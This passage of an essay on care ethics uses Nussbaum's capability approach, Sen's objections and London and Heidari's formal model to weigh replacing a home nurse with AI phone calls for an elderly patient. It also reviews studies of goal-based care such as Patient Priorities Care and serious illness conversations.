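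Among companion robots, Sharkey pays most attention to Paro, which looks like a baby seal and responds to stroking. She repeats a report by Paro's inventor, Takanori Shibata, about a woman with dementia who hadn't spoken for over a year. The woman joined other residents at a table with a Paro, pulled it towards her, and began to talk about the animals on the farm where she grew up. Afterwards she communicated a little with staff and family. This is one anecdote from the robot's inventor. The woman also had other people around her in the home, so the anecdote is better evidence for adding a robot to human care than for replacing that care.

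All three types of robot can raise some capabilities and lower others, depending largely on how people use them. Sharkey's method is therefore good for identifying effects to look for, including ones a safety test would miss, but it can't measure how large those effects are or how often they happen.

Sharkey also finds faults in the list itself. It omits privacy, which reports on dignity in care always seem to mention, so she has to derive it from the part of affiliation that concerns humiliation. Nussbaum gives all ten capabilities equal weight, but access to jobs may matter less to someone near the end of life. Nussbaum's ban on trade-offs is also a problem, because a robot that restricts the movement of a person with dementia by stopping them from going out at night may let them stay at home instead of moving into care. Sharkey suggests asking older people which trade-offs they would accept,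 as Wolff and de-Shalit did when they interviewed disadvantaged people in Israel and Britain about the ten capabilities.

The list applies to carers as well as patients. A lifting robot can make a nurse's work less exhausting. Vallor's argument in *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011) about what carers could lose rests partly on the capability approach. In *Social Assistive Robotics*, Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024) criticise the ethics of care robots more generally for concentrating on the individual user and the robot. The table for Mrs A has this fault, because it leaves out the nurse and whoever gets the nurse's hour instead.

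### From a capability to a design requirement

So far the list has been used to judge existing or proposed systems. Jacobs (2020), in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, wants designers to use it from the start. She builds on Value Sensitive Design, an established method in which designers study the values of the people a product will affect and try to build the product around those values. She objects to using that method alone because people may not value what they ought to. Nussbaum's list gives designers a moral standard that doesn't depend on what people say they value.

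Her example is an imaginary chatbot that provides therapy for problems such as depression and anxiety. She picks six capabilities for it: health, emotions, affiliation, play, practical reason and control over one's environment. Designers choose capabilities by starting from all ten and imagining what the technology might do. If they worry that chatbots could weaken human friendships, they include affiliation. If they worry that only rich people will still see human therapists, they include health and control over one's environment. They then discuss the selection with patients, therapists, families and others, and keep revising it as they build and test prototypes.

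Jacobs chose six capabilities herself for an imaginary case, without these discussions. Surprisingly, she left out life, although some people who use a therapy chatbot will be suicidal. She covered emergencies under health, so the omission may do no harm here, but another designer could have chosen a different six.

The next step is to turn each capability into a norm and then into a design requirement. For example, affiliation could lead to the norm that users should be able to have confidential conversations, which could then lead to a requirement for encryption. Health could lead to the norm that qualified professionals should guide people with mental health problems, and so to a requirement that professionals monitor the conversations, which would conflict with the requirement to encrypt them.

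Jacobs recommends looking for a design that satisfies both norms. The chatbot could encrypt conversations, offer a panic button that calls a human professional, or ask for an emergency contact. It could also begin with a self-assessment that sends people with severe problems to a human instead. These are reasonable ideas, but they don't remove the conflict. A panic button only helps people who recognise that they are in danger and want help. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the messages, but the chatbot needs the decrypted text, so if it runs on the company's computers, the company may be able to read the messages too.

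When no design can secure every capability, Nussbaum says it becomes "a purely practical question what to do next", and the list will give designers little help in answering it. Jacobs also admits that there is no satisfying way to tell when a design has done enough, which is the same question Coeckelbergh raises about the threshold.

Her method is still useful for Mrs A because it can produce requirements that have nothing to do with software. The capability of affiliation, for example, might lead to the norm that Mrs A should regularly talk to someone who knows her. The service could then be required to arrange a visitor before it ends the nurse's visits.

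Researchers in the Netherlands have tried this approach on a project called DECIDE-VerA. Krom and Villalobos (2023), in *Formative ethical analysis*, examined an AI tool, then early in development, that predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease in people under 50. Doctors and patients would use its predictions to decide together what to do, so the tool would assist human care rather than replace it.

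Krom and Villalobos count each of the ten capabilities as relevant if people need it to use the tool, or if the tool could affect it. They find affiliation highly relevant because biased data could lead to discrimination, and patients who don't trust their doctor may hold back information or stay away. Control over one's environment matters because employers might use the risk scores in hiring. A study of the tool's accuracy would probably not have revealed either problem.

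However, Krom and Villalobos find a possible connection to almost everything on the list, even other species, through AI's environmental footprint. The list therefore works better for prompting questions than for narrowing them down. They set no thresholds and leave it to later workshops to find out what patients and doctors think. They point out that only evidence can show whether the tool improves anyone's health.

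Asking what people need in order to use a system is particularly helpful when AI replaces human care. A phone call requires Mrs A to notice a symptom and describe it, whereas a nurse might see it without being told. Jacobs would class this problem under conversion factors, which for her chatbot include whether users can put their troubles into words. Krom and Villalobos add that patients can give informed consent to a technology without being able to benefit from it. A consent form signed by Mrs A therefore wouldn't show that the calls had given her any real opportunity.

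### Attachment to people and attachment to things

Felber and colleagues argue that we can't determine from Nussbaum's list of capabilities when a robot may replace a person. Emotions, as Nussbaum describes them, include attachments to things as well as people, which seems to include robots, but affiliation involves concern for other human beings, which seems to exclude them. Nussbaum also lets societies realise the capabilities in different ways. So before we can apply the list, we have to decide for ourselves whether talking to a robot counts as social interaction.

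Felber and colleagues give the example of Anna, who visits her grandmother once a week and buys her Pepper, a robot with a human-like face. The grandmother enjoys the robot's company, and it keeps her mind active and gives her and Anna something to talk about. But Anna feels less guilty about staying away, so she visits less often, which may disappoint her grandmother. Felber and colleagues find it hard to judge whether the robot has been good or bad for the grandmother's capabilities overall.

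Nussbaum could reply that we shouldn't look for an overall result, because her rule forbids us to subtract a loss of affiliation from a gain in emotions. On her view, we should ask whether the grandmother still has enough of each. If she now sees too little of other people, her fondness for Pepper doesn't make up for it. The two capabilities also conflict less than they seem to, because an attachment can count towards emotions without counting towards affiliation. Nussbaum's description of affiliation is ambiguous, though, because it also mentions "various forms of social interaction", which could include a chat with a machine.

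Felber and colleagues prefer to ask about social dignity, the sense of dignity that rises or falls with how other people treat us. This works well for tasks such as using the toilet or washing. Most adults would rather do these alone, so a machine might protect a patient's dignity better than a nurse could. The list handles these cases badly because it doesn't include privacy as a separate item. But Felber and colleagues acknowledge that machines couldn't yet do this work without human help when they wrote, and that using a machine would make some patients more isolated if help with washing was their only human contact.

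Social dignity doesn't seem any easier to apply to other tasks. They conclude that Pepper is good for the grandmother's dignity because it helps maintain her relationship with Anna. But Anna still visits less and her grandmother may still mind, which is what made the case difficult. Social dignity also depends on how patients perceive their treatment, so a patient who had come to expect very little might not feel that anything was wrong.

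### When technology changes what a capability means

In a 2012 chapter, Coeckelbergh argues that technology changes what the capabilities mean, so the standard can shift while we are using it. This deeper problem also affects his own three questions. His example is a fictional "Care Capsule", a partly closed system that houses, monitors and cares for people over 100. In Sharkey's summary, Grandpa lives in a sealed pod away from other people and meets his social needs through online networks. We would probably say he was isolated, but people who had grown up with capsules might think he had plenty of company.

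Some changes like this are harmless. The telephone changed what it means to keep in touch, and nobody would now say Mrs A was alone in the relevant sense while on the phone to an old friend. But if AI calls became so common that people counted them as having someone to talk to, the calls would pass the test for affiliation only because people had got used to them and lowered the standard.

Coeckelbergh thinks the meaning of the capabilities is open to interpretation and negotiation, which leaves room for both kinds of change. As a safeguard, Mrs A and her service could agree on what affiliation means for her before the calls begin. If either later wanted to change the definition, they would need a better reason than the fact that the calls meet the new one.

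It would also matter whether Mrs A still had a real alternative to the AI's calls. If she had regular visitors and came to think of the calls as company too, we might learn something from her about what can count as company. Her view would be much weaker evidence if the calls were all she had.

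## Who decides what counts: a fixed list or the patient's own goals

Suppose Mrs A's service asks her about the change before it starts, and she says she doesn't mind losing the nurse. By Nussbaum's list, this is an important loss because the nurse is her only regular company, but by what she says she wants, she loses nothing important. The service has to decide which judgement to act on. Sen and Nussbaum agree on most of the capability approach, but they have long disagreed about a similar question, whether anyone should fix a list of capabilities in advance.

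### The case for a list

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, argues, as Sen does, that people who have had poor options for a long time often stop wanting better ones. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that someone has lowered or reshaped to fit what is available. Sen used the idea against economists who measure progress by how satisfied people are, because women who are used to second-class status may say they are content. Nussbaum concludes that what society owes people has to be partly independent of what they currently prefer.

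Older people in care have many reasons to lower their expectations. In the Swiss interviews by Tian and colleagues, one nursing-home resident said of the long waits for help, "We have to be happy that we have someone to do it." Another said she had a bad reputation for never ringing the bell, because she didn't want to call someone over a dropped handkerchief. Neither remark proves that the speaker's preferences have adapted, and the second may express a lifelong belief in self-reliance. But if a service responds only to complaints, people who have learned not to complain will get the least help.

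A list also covers people who can't speak for themselves. Nussbaum criticises theories that treat justice as a contract between free, equal and independent adults and leave everyone else's needs for later. Everybody begins life dependent on others, and many people end it that way. She also rejects the idea that care matters only because it helps people become independent again, since some people with severe disabilities or dementia never will. She thinks they have a claim to care simply because they are human beings who need it. A method that relies on patients' stated goals has a similar problem to the contract theories, because it starts with people who can state their goals.

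Patients may also fail to ask for things they are owed. Nussbaum points out that some motorcyclists would pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay very little to keep their vote. She still thinks people are entitled to vote but not to ride without a helmet. So how much someone would mind losing something is a poor guide to whether they have a right to it. Mrs A may never list "having someone to complain to" among her goals, and may miss it only when something goes wrong.

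### Sen's case against a fixed list

In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) objects to a single, final list of capabilities that theorists choose without public discussion, which he calls a "grand mausoleum". One reason is that people need different lists for different purposes. He accepts lists in general and has written several. When he helped to design the United Nations' Human Development Index, he used a very short list that the available statistics could cover. He also thinks Nussbaum's list is extremely useful for setting out minimal rights.

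Which capabilities matter also depends on circumstances, which change. Sen thinks it was reasonable for India to concentrate on basic health and elementary education when it became independent in 1947, but internet access has since become important too. Public discussion can also reveal overlooked capabilities, as when feminist economists drew attention to freedom from fixed family roles. A capability left off a final list gets a weight of zero for every purpose, whatever people learn later.

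Sen also doubts that anyone can settle the relative importance of capabilities in advance. If being well nourished always ranked above having shelter, the smallest improvement in someone's diet would outweigh losing their home. He thinks the weights should depend on how badly off people are in each respect. Patients' priorities can similarly change with their condition. Mrs A may care about little except pain relief in the week after her operation, and a month later care most about getting out of the house.

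In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), Sen says that people should choose and weigh capabilities through public reasoning in each context. This requires them to examine one another's reasons, and Sen wants them to hear from outsiders too, in case a whole community shares a prejudice. His argument supports giving patients a say in writing the standards that a service uses, but it does not by itself show that each patient should set her own. That needs a further argument, such as one based on the fact that people with the same opportunities can have quite different ideas of a good life.

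Sen's objection about zero weights also applies to patients' goals. If the service judges Mrs A's care only by the three goals she happens to mention, it gives everything else a weight of zero.

Nussbaum replies that her list is open to revision, and that she keeps it abstract so that each country can work out the details democratically. But she insists that a theory of justice needs some definite content. She thinks Sen already relies on a list, because he regularly condemns societies that neglect women's health and education. So they mainly disagree about whether a philosopher can declare something an entitlement before the public has accepted it. Nussbaum thinks so, and gives the example of Martin Luther King, whose demands were justified long before most people agreed with them.

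*Making capability lists* also defends the philosopher's list against the democratic one. A good reason to take this side is that a public discussion is fair only if people can take part in it, so they need some capabilities before it begins. Mrs A, for example, can't attend a meeting about home care if she can't get down the stairs.

### When others may decide for the patient

A fixed list may be paternalistic, meaning that it may interfere with people's choices for their own good. Nussbaum's main answer is that governments should secure capabilities and leave people free not to use them. The Amish, for example, believe it is wrong to take part in politics, but they can support everyone's right to vote as long as nobody makes them vote. On this view, the service should make sure Mrs A can have company but shouldn't make her accept a visitor.

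This answer doesn't quite settle Mrs A's case, because she says she doesn't mind losing the option. The nurse may always have been in a hurry and Mrs A may prefer her own company, she may have learned to expect very little, or she may think that other patients need the nurse more. Lorgelly, Lawson and colleagues (2010) explain in *Outcome Measurement in Economic Evaluations of Public Health Interventions* that Sen separates people's own wellbeing from their "agency goals", which can concern other people's wellbeing or causes outside themselves. If Mrs A is giving up her nurse for someone sicker, she is stating an agency goal. The service should respect that goal, but it isn't evidence that she will be as well off without the nurse. The service could ask her whether she would keep the visits if nobody else had to go without.

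Coeckelbergh briefly defends some paternalism. He recognises that people could use his account to justify treating patients without their consent, and replies that we have to balance capabilities against other ethical principles. But he thinks others may sometimes decide for a patient, for example when she lacks the capability to plan her own life and their decision serves her dignity and helps to restore her capabilities.

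A care home may want a talking device to replace the evening carer of a man with advanced dementia. He can't weigh the options, so somebody has to do it for him, and Coeckelbergh is surely right that this can be justified. But nobody can restore his ability to plan, so the decision has to depend on his dignity and on what he can still do, such as enjoying music or holding someone's hand. He may also still have clear wishes. If he turns away from the device and reaches for the carer, that should count for a lot, even though he couldn't plan his week. Coeckelbergh's short defence doesn't cover how much weight to give such signs.

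In many legal systems, whoever decides for a patient is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, given the patient's own values. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, trace this "substituted judgment" standard to English law in 1860. If the man always hated talking machines, that counts against the device even if he now smiles at it. Critics point out that relatives often don't know what the patient would have wanted. A list is particularly useful then, because it at least reminds whoever decides to consider the man's friendships, feelings and enjoyment as well as his safety.

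Mrs A is different, because she can plan her own life. Coeckelbergh's defence therefore gives the service no reason to overrule her. London and Heidari reach the same result by a more detailed route. Their example is a man so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto the wrong train, and a friend who pulls him off. They think that paternalism towards a competent adult is justified only if it meets four tests:

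- The person who interferes knows what the other would choose after proper thought.
- The other person is unaware of some fact that would change their choice.
- There is no way to tell them in time.
- The interference doesn't impose burdens greater than the risk it prevents.

Forcing nurse visits on Mrs A would fail the third test, because the service could instead tell her why it is worried. Continuing to offer the visits isn't paternalistic, since she can turn them down.

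Tian and colleagues argue for an objective minimum of care, which carers have a duty to provide access to even if they and the older person both think it is unnecessary. Their example of this duty is fairly mild. If both see emergency alerts as pointless, the carer should at least help the older person explore what this preference means. For Mrs A, this would mean finding out why she doesn't mind losing the nurse before treating her answer as consent.

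### Health as the ability to reach vital goals

The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt defined health in terms of people's goals. On his account, a person is healthy if she can reach her vital goals in standard circumstances. Vital goals are those she must reach to be at least minimally happy in the long run. Venkatapuram (2012), in *Health, Vital Goals, and Central Human Capabilities*, keeps the structure of this theory but replaces the vital goals with Nussbaum's central capabilities.

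Nordenfelt counts people as healthy if they can acquire the relevant abilities, even if they don't have them yet. A farmer who moves from Africa to a Nordic country may be unable to support herself at first, but she is still healthy if she can learn to farm there. He calls this a second-order ability, meaning the ability to follow a training programme that would give you the ability you lack. Mrs A can't manage the stairs today, but she has the second-order ability if she can complete her exercises. If she can't do them without the nurse, ending the visits could make her less healthy in Nordenfelt's sense, even if her hip stays the same.

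Venkatapuram likes this theory but finds three weaknesses in it, including that Nordenfelt never says what the vital goals are. Another is that Nordenfelt refers to "standard circumstances", which could excuse bad conditions just because they are common. Where patriarchal customs damage women's health, a woman might count as healthy by local standards. Similarly, if it became normal for people of Mrs A's age to see nobody all week, her loneliness could be overlooked when judging her health.

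The remaining weakness of Nordenfelt's theory is that it makes health depend too much on what people happen to want. The philosopher Thomas Schramme describes Lily, a high jumper who is unhappy because she has failed to become an accomplished athlete. The theory seems to imply that she is unhealthy, though she has no disease, and that she could become healthy by lowering her ambitions. Nordenfelt answers that health comes in degrees and that Lily is only slightly below the optimum. But the opposite case is also a problem, because a cheerful person with a serious impairment might count as healthy. This is the problem of adaptive preferences again, since a service could improve its patients' health, as the theory defines it, by persuading them to want less.

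When Nussbaum's capabilities replace vital goals, Lily is healthy but disappointed, and the cheerful person's impairment still counts if it puts some capability below its threshold. Health becomes what Venkatapuram calls a meta-capability, an overall ability to achieve a set of basic capabilities. One difficulty is that Nussbaum's list already includes good health. Venkatapuram suggests that she means avoiding disease and impairment, which would be one part of health in his broader sense.

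Venkatapuram's definition makes it harder for Mrs A's service to say that her isolation isn't a health problem. He doesn't expect surgeons to do anything except surgery, but he wants health policy to cover everything that affects the basic capabilities. His proposal leaves little room for her own goals, though. He says the list allows for some subjective experience, but the list still determines whether she is healthy. He also says we could use a different list if Nussbaum's caused trouble, which leaves open who should write it.

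### Lists that begin with interviews

Researchers can also write a list by asking people what matters to them. Health economists have done this for the ICECAP measures, a family of short questionnaires about capabilities. The interviews for each version were with the kind of people it was meant for:

| Version | Who the researchers interviewed | Items |
|---|---|---|
| ICECAP-O, for older people | 40 people aged 65 and over, living in private households | Attachment, role, enjoyment, security, control |
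| ICECAP-A, for adults in general | Adults from the general population | Attachment, stability, achievement, enjoyment, autonomy |
| ICECAP-SCM, for care at the end of life | People at various points in the approach to death | Having a say, being with people who care, physical suffering, emotional suffering, dignity, support, being prepared |

The older people first talked about things that affected their lives, such as their health, money and surroundings. The five items emerged only after the interviewers probed further. The researchers hadn't expected to find that a reduced ability to pursue them limited people's lives, and this result led them to the capability approach.

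The older people's list overlaps with Nussbaum's on attachment, enjoyment and control. It also includes "role", meaning doing something that you or other people value, which has no obvious place on Nussbaum's list outside paid work. Role could easily matter to Mrs A. She might make the nurse a cup of tea or give her gardening advice, but an AI system that phones her doesn't need anything from her. This apparent gap in Nussbaum's list supports Sen's view that theorists working alone will miss things. However, the older people's five items don't mention animals and nature, which Nussbaum includes.

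Kinghorn and Coast (2018), in *Assessing the capability to experience a 'good death'*, also tested the end-of-life version by interviewing 20 experts in health economics, nursing and allied professions, medicine, psychology and philosophy. They followed criteria from the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, who says researchers should defend a list openly, explain their method, consider both what is ideal and what is practical, and leave out nothing important. They asked what matters at the end of life before showing anyone the questionnaire, to avoid influencing the answers.

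Of the themes the experts mentioned, only acknowledging that the patient is dying had no direct match on the list. Kinghorn and Coast note that patients who are unaware of this have little opportunity to prepare for death. Patients may not raise the theme themselves, because a patient who doesn't know she is dying can't ask for help in facing it. Interviewing patients first and experts afterwards therefore seems better than relying on either group alone.

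These measures address much of Sen's objection about who writes the list, but they don't show how much each item matters to a particular patient. Researchers calculate one set of weights from many people's answers and apply it to everyone. Kinghorn and Coast say that such measures help health systems decide which treatments to offer, but that services don't typically use them to guide an individual's care. A low score for attachment could alert Mrs A's service to a problem, but it wouldn't show whether she would rather have a nurse, a neighbour or more time with her daughter.

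### A formal model with room for both

London and Heidari combine a list with a person's own goals in a mathematical model, which they adapt from Sen. They restrict it to adults who are competent to make their own decisions. The basic symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example for Mrs A |
|---|---|---|
| x | The resources she uses, including information and AI systems | Her pension, a walking frame, the AI's calls |
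| c | Her personal characteristics | A weak hip, good eyesight |
| s | The conditions of the society she lives in | Safe pavements, a bus route |
| f | A way of using her resources | Taking the frame to the shop each morning |
| b | The functionings that result | Walking to the shop, eating well |

In the central equation, b = f(x; s, c), what Mrs A does and is (b) depends on her resources (x) and how she uses them (f), given her society (s) and her characteristics (c). She can choose among the resources open to her and the ways of using them, but she can't change s or c at the moment of choice. Her freedom, Q, is the set of every b she could reach through these choices.

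London and Heidari then pick out two parts of Q. One, Q*, contains the combinations that reach the threshold for every basic capability at once, with Nussbaum's ten capabilities as the basic ones. There must be a single life open to Mrs A that includes enough safety and enough company, not one possible life in which she is safe and another in which she has company.

The other part, M, contains every combination in Q that no other combination in Q beats by her own values. One combination beats another if it serves each of her considered goals at least as well and at least one of them better. The model uses a function, v, to rate how well each combination serves each goal, and it keeps the ratings separate instead of adding them up.

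Suppose Mrs A has two goals, walking by herself and seeing her friends, and we rate each from 0 to 3. With the nurse's help on the stairs, she could have a life rated (3, 1), in which she walks a lot and sees a few friends, or one rated (1, 3), in which she walks less and sees more friends. Neither life is better on both goals, so both are in M and the choice is hers. London and Heidari warn against reducing a life to crude scores like these, but the scores make the logic easier to follow.

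The model sets two necessary conditions for any change that affects her to be morally permissible:

1. If Q* contained something before the change, it must still contain something afterwards. At least one life open to her must meet every threshold.
2. For every b in M, the new set of options must contain some b′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b). Each of her best lives must still be available, or there must be another that is at least as good for every one of her goals.

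A change can meet both conditions without doing her any good. London and Heidari say that it brings a meaningful benefit if it does either of the following, so each is sufficient by itself:

- It improves Q*. For every life that met the thresholds, there is still one at least as good in terms of the basic capabilities, and at least one life is better.
- It improves M. For every life that was best by her own values, there is still one at least as good for all her goals, and at least one is better.

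Suppose the service keeps the nurse and adds an AI system that can play the radio and read out the weather. Mrs A can now do things she couldn't do before, so Q is larger. But her best lives are still (3, 1) and (1, 3), because the system doesn't help her get to the shop or her friends. London and Heidari call this a weak benefit, and give the similar example of a smart speaker that plays music on request. If the system also arranged lifts to her friends' houses, she might be able to reach (3, 2), which is better than (3, 1) and so would be a meaningful benefit.

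Now suppose the service replaces the nurse with the same AI system. Without practice on the stairs, the life with the most walking that Mrs A can achieve might be rated (2, 1). No life she can achieve now matches (3, 1), so the change fails Condition 2, however many new things she can ask the AI system to do. The service could fix this by paying someone else to practise with her.

The model is least reliable for patients who are already below a threshold. If one visit a week was never enough company for Mrs A, and she had no other source of it, Q* was empty before the change and Condition 1 doesn't apply. London and Heidari add that the change must at least not worsen her access to the basic capabilities. Their formula for improving Q* has a similar problem, because it requires an existing life in Q* to improve on. Taken literally, it doesn't count lifting someone above the threshold for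 the first time as an improvement, although they describe this as the most significant kind of benefit. Their intention is clear, but anyone using the formula would need to correct it.

### How paternalism, deception and domination fail the conditions

London and Heidari use the model to explain several ways of wronging people, including unjustified paternalism, which means limiting someone's options for her own good without passing their four tests. One of their examples is someone who buys a monitoring system for another person because the buyer values her safety more than she does. If Mrs A cares a lot about living unobserved, and every life now open to her involves being watched, the sensor fails Condition 2. It could still bring a meaningful benefit by Nussbaum's list, since it makes her safer and privacy isn't a separate item. If she can switch the sensor off, she can still live unobserved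 and the problem mostly disappears.

The model treats information as a resource, so deception affects Mrs A's options through x. Someone might hide how much the sensor records, or not tell her that she is allowed to keep the nurse, and she can't use an option she doesn't know about. The deception fails Condition 2 if it takes away one of her best lives, and Condition 1 if it leaves her with no life that meets every threshold.

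Domination is broader, and means having so much power over a person's information or circumstances that she does what you want regardless of her values. Mrs A depends on her service, so it could get her to agree to almost anything by hinting that difficult patients wait longer for help. Her agreement would then be little evidence of her goals. London and Heidari think domination usually fails one of the two conditions, except when the choice is trivial.

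The two conditions combine both sides of the dispute by using the list to set a minimum and judging changes above it by the person's own goals. But the model doesn't solve the problem of adaptive preferences. If Mrs A has given up on seeing her friends, seeing them may no longer be one of her goals, in which case losing the chance won't count against the change under Condition 2. London and Heidari require her values to be well informed and considered, but they don't explain how to tell whether she has lowered them.

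In that case only the thresholds protect her, and in the model these can vary with c. London and Heidari allow this because some profound disabilities make certain levels impossible to reach. The exception is reasonable, but a service could abuse it by deciding that 81-year-olds need less company.

Sen points out another limit of judging people's freedom by their options. He imagines a woman who has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities order her to go out, she does what she wanted, but they have still violated her freedom. Sen concludes that capabilities can't fully capture whether a process is fair. An unfair process can also meet London and Heidari's conditions. If the AI's calls would have been Mrs A's first choice anyway, the service could impose them without asking her and still meet both conditions. That would still wrong her, so the service should ask her even if it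 is sure what she will say.

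## How patients' goals are elicited and scored

If Mrs A's service asks her a general question about what she wants, she might say that she wants to keep well and not be a burden, which is too vague to plan her care around. Clinicians have therefore developed structured conversations that turn broad answers into goals they can act on. Two examples are Patient Priorities Care, for older people with several long-term illnesses, and the serious illness conversation, for people who may not have long to live.

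### Patient Priorities Care

Clinical guidelines mostly address one disease at a time, which causes problems for people who have several. According to *Guiding Post-Hospital Recovery by ‘What Matters’*, older adults with three or more chronic conditions spend an average of two hours a day on health-care tasks, and receive one recommended drug that worsens another of their conditions. Mary Tinetti, a geriatrician at Yale, and her colleagues designed Patient Priorities Care to choose between competing treatments based on the patient's own goals.

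Tinetti, Hashmi and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Priorities–Aligned Care for Older Adults With Multiple Conditions*, describe how it works. A trained facilitator, such as a nurse, talks to the patient by phone, with a relative if the patient wants one there. They work through four topics, shown here with answers that the fictional Mrs A might give:

1. Values, or what matters most to her. She values her independence and her friends.
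2. Outcome goals, which have to be specific, realistic and something people can act on. She wants to walk to the shop by herself every week.
3. Care preferences, meaning what she is and isn't willing to do to reach her goals. She will do exercises every day but won't take a sleeping pill that leaves her groggy.
4. The top priority, which is the health problem she most wants her clinicians to work on. She chooses her unsteadiness on the stairs.

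The facilitator puts the answers in her medical record. At the next appointment, her clinician uses them to decide with her which treatments to start, stop or continue. The clinician suggests trying something to see if it helps her get to the shop, instead of telling her that she needs a drug to prevent a disease.

Clinicians often don't know what to try. Tinetti, Dindo and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges and strategies in patients’ health priorities-aligned decision-making for older adults*, studied 21 meetings at which clinicians discussed 35 of their patients. The typical patient had 19 active problems and 10 prescription drugs, so clinicians could not be sure what was making a patient dizzy or tired. The group's approach was to change one thing, wait a couple of months, and check whether the patient had got closer to her goal. They also advised aiming treatment at the activity rather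 than the symptom. Mrs A's treatment could therefore succeed if she was getting to the shop, even if her hip still hurt.

Some clinicians knew what their patients wanted but went back to the guidelines anyway. One clinician admitted not having discussed a patient's goals and added, "My goal is to fix her blood pressure." Another, a family clinician, wanted to take a woman in her nineties off a blood thinner because of what mattered most to her, but the cardiologist replied by quoting studies. The cardiologist had a point, because a stroke could end every activity the woman cared about, and people who are asked for their goals may not think to mention the disasters they want to avoid.

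When clinicians ask older people about the goals of their health care, the answers are often not medical. In *Outcome Goals and Health Care Preferences of Older Adults*, 163 people named 459 goals, and the most common concerned relational capabilities. Activities with family and friends made up 24.2% of the goals, compared with 6.1% for shopping, 4.6% for exercising and 4.4% for living independently.

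### Trials of Patient Priorities Care

The main trial took place in Connecticut in 2017 and 2018. *Association of Patient Priorities-Aligned Decision-Making With Patient Outcomes* (Tinetti, Naik and colleagues, 2019) compared 163 patients whose clinicians had trained in the method to 203 patients who received usual care at another site of the same practice. It followed both groups for up to nine months.

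Patients in the first group came to find their treatment less of a burden, and their scores on a 150-point scale fell by 5 points more than those of patients under usual care (P = 0.01). Clinicians stopped medicines for 52.0% of the first group, against 33.8% under usual care, and ordered diagnostic tests for 80.8%, against 86.4%. The groups didn't differ on questionnaires about the quality of their chronic-illness care or about sharing decisions with their clinician. The researchers didn't randomise patients. They adjusted for known differences between the patients, but the two sites may have differed in other ways.

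The 2024 trial repeated the comparison at two Cleveland Clinic practices, again without randomisation, with 129 patients receiving Patient Priorities Care and 135 receiving usual care. The results at follow-up were:

| Outcome | Patient Priorities Care | Usual care | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment burden (0 to 150, lower is better) | 12.7 | 17.9 | 0.07 |
| Clinician asked what the patient thought best when prescribing | 72.5% | 52.1% | 0.07 |
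| Patient gave the top score for shared decisions | 58.5% | 61.9% | 0.69 |
| Social roles and activities (6 to 30, higher is better) | 21.9 | 21.6 | 0.75 |
| Days in a year spent in hospital or similar care, or dead | 8.7 | 13.4 | 0.27 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the pandemic forced the researchers to halve their planned enrolment, so they could easily have missed a real effect. The gap in treatment burden is also almost the same size as in Connecticut, so it seems reasonable to believe that the method makes treatment somewhat less of a burden. There is much less reason to think that it gets people more of what they asked for, because the groups were nearly identical on social activities, the measure closest to the goals that patients most often name.

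Randomised evidence would be more convincing. The US veterans' health system has been promoting the method since 2020 (Ritchey, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025, *Dissemination of Patient Priorities Care*) and has completed a trial that randomised 420 older veterans. The trial excluded people with dementia or complete hearing loss and anyone who needed a translator (VA Office of Research and Development, *Effect of Patient Priorities Care Implementation in Older Veterans*), so we won't learn much from its results, whatever they are, about the patients who find it hardest to say what they want.

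### Serious illness conversations

Ariadne Labs, a health research centre in Boston, developed a guide for talking to seriously ill patients about their future care. Hospitals have since adapted it. In the version set out in Stanford Medicine's *Serious Illness Conversation Guide*, the clinician goes through five steps:

1. Ask permission to talk about the patient's health and what matters to them.
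2. Ask what they understand about their illness and how much they want to know about what may lie ahead.
3. Share the outlook, which may be a range of time, a warning that everyday activities could get harder, or an admission that nobody can predict what will happen. Then stop talking, and respond to the patient's feelings.
4. Ask about their goals, worries and sources of strength, the activities they can't imagine living without, how much they would go through for the chance of more time, and how much their family knows about their wishes.
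5. Repeat back what they said, recommend a plan that fits it, and ask what they think of the plan.

The order matters because people's goals depend on what they expect. Someone who thinks she has ten years to live may want to save her strength for treatment, but she may want to go home if she learns she has three months.

Most patients seem to value these conversations. In a US cancer trial, 79% of those who had one called it worthwhile and 56% felt closer to their clinician, according to *Patient and clinician experience of a serious illness conversation guide in oncology*. McGlinchey, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *‘It’s given us the opportunity’*, interviewed 14 patients in two English hospitals. Many said the conversation helped them plan and find a different kind of hope, though some were still frightened. These patients had all agreed to both the conversation and the interview, so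 people who found the subject unbearable were probably missing.

It is harder to show that the conversations change anything. Ouchi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults*, randomised 141 seriously ill patients in Boston to usual care or to a video conversation of about 15 minutes with a research nurse. A month later, the two groups were about equally ready to talk to their doctors about end-of-life care (3.37 and 3.32 out of 5), which was the trial's main outcome. After six months, however, clinicians had recorded the wishes of 31.4% of the patients who had spoken to a nurse, compared with 12.7% of the others.

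Ouchi and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because many patients realised during the conversation that they had never really discussed the subject before, and so rated their own readiness lower afterwards. This is plausible, and it is a reason for caution when judging such conversations by questionnaire, since a good conversation may leave patients less satisfied with what they have done so far.

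Even a clearly stated preference may have no effect on treatment. The ASCO Post's *Treatment Modifications and Outcomes for Older Adults With Advanced Cancer* describes an analysis in which fewer than one in ten older patients put living longer ahead of quality of life. Doctors modified treatment about as often for patients who put survival first as for those who didn't (risk ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.27).

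### Scoring the goals

Neither trial of Patient Priorities Care scored patients' progress toward their own goals. Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced a method for doing this, goal attainment scaling, in 1968 to evaluate mental health services. Tinetti and colleagues mention a small study that found the method feasible in primary care for people with several conditions.

Before treatment starts, the patient and clinician describe five possible results for each goal. They score the result they expect as 0, better results as +1 or +2, and worse ones as −1 or −2. Mrs A's scales might look like this:

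| Score | Walking to the shop | Sleeping through the night | Having a proper conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Alone, most days | Every night | Most days |
| +1 | Alone, once a week | Five or six nights a week | Twice a week |
| 0 | With someone, once a week | Three or four nights a week | Once a week |
| −1 | Gets as far as the gate | One or two nights a week | Once or twice a month |
| −2 | Stays indoors | No nights | Less than once a month |

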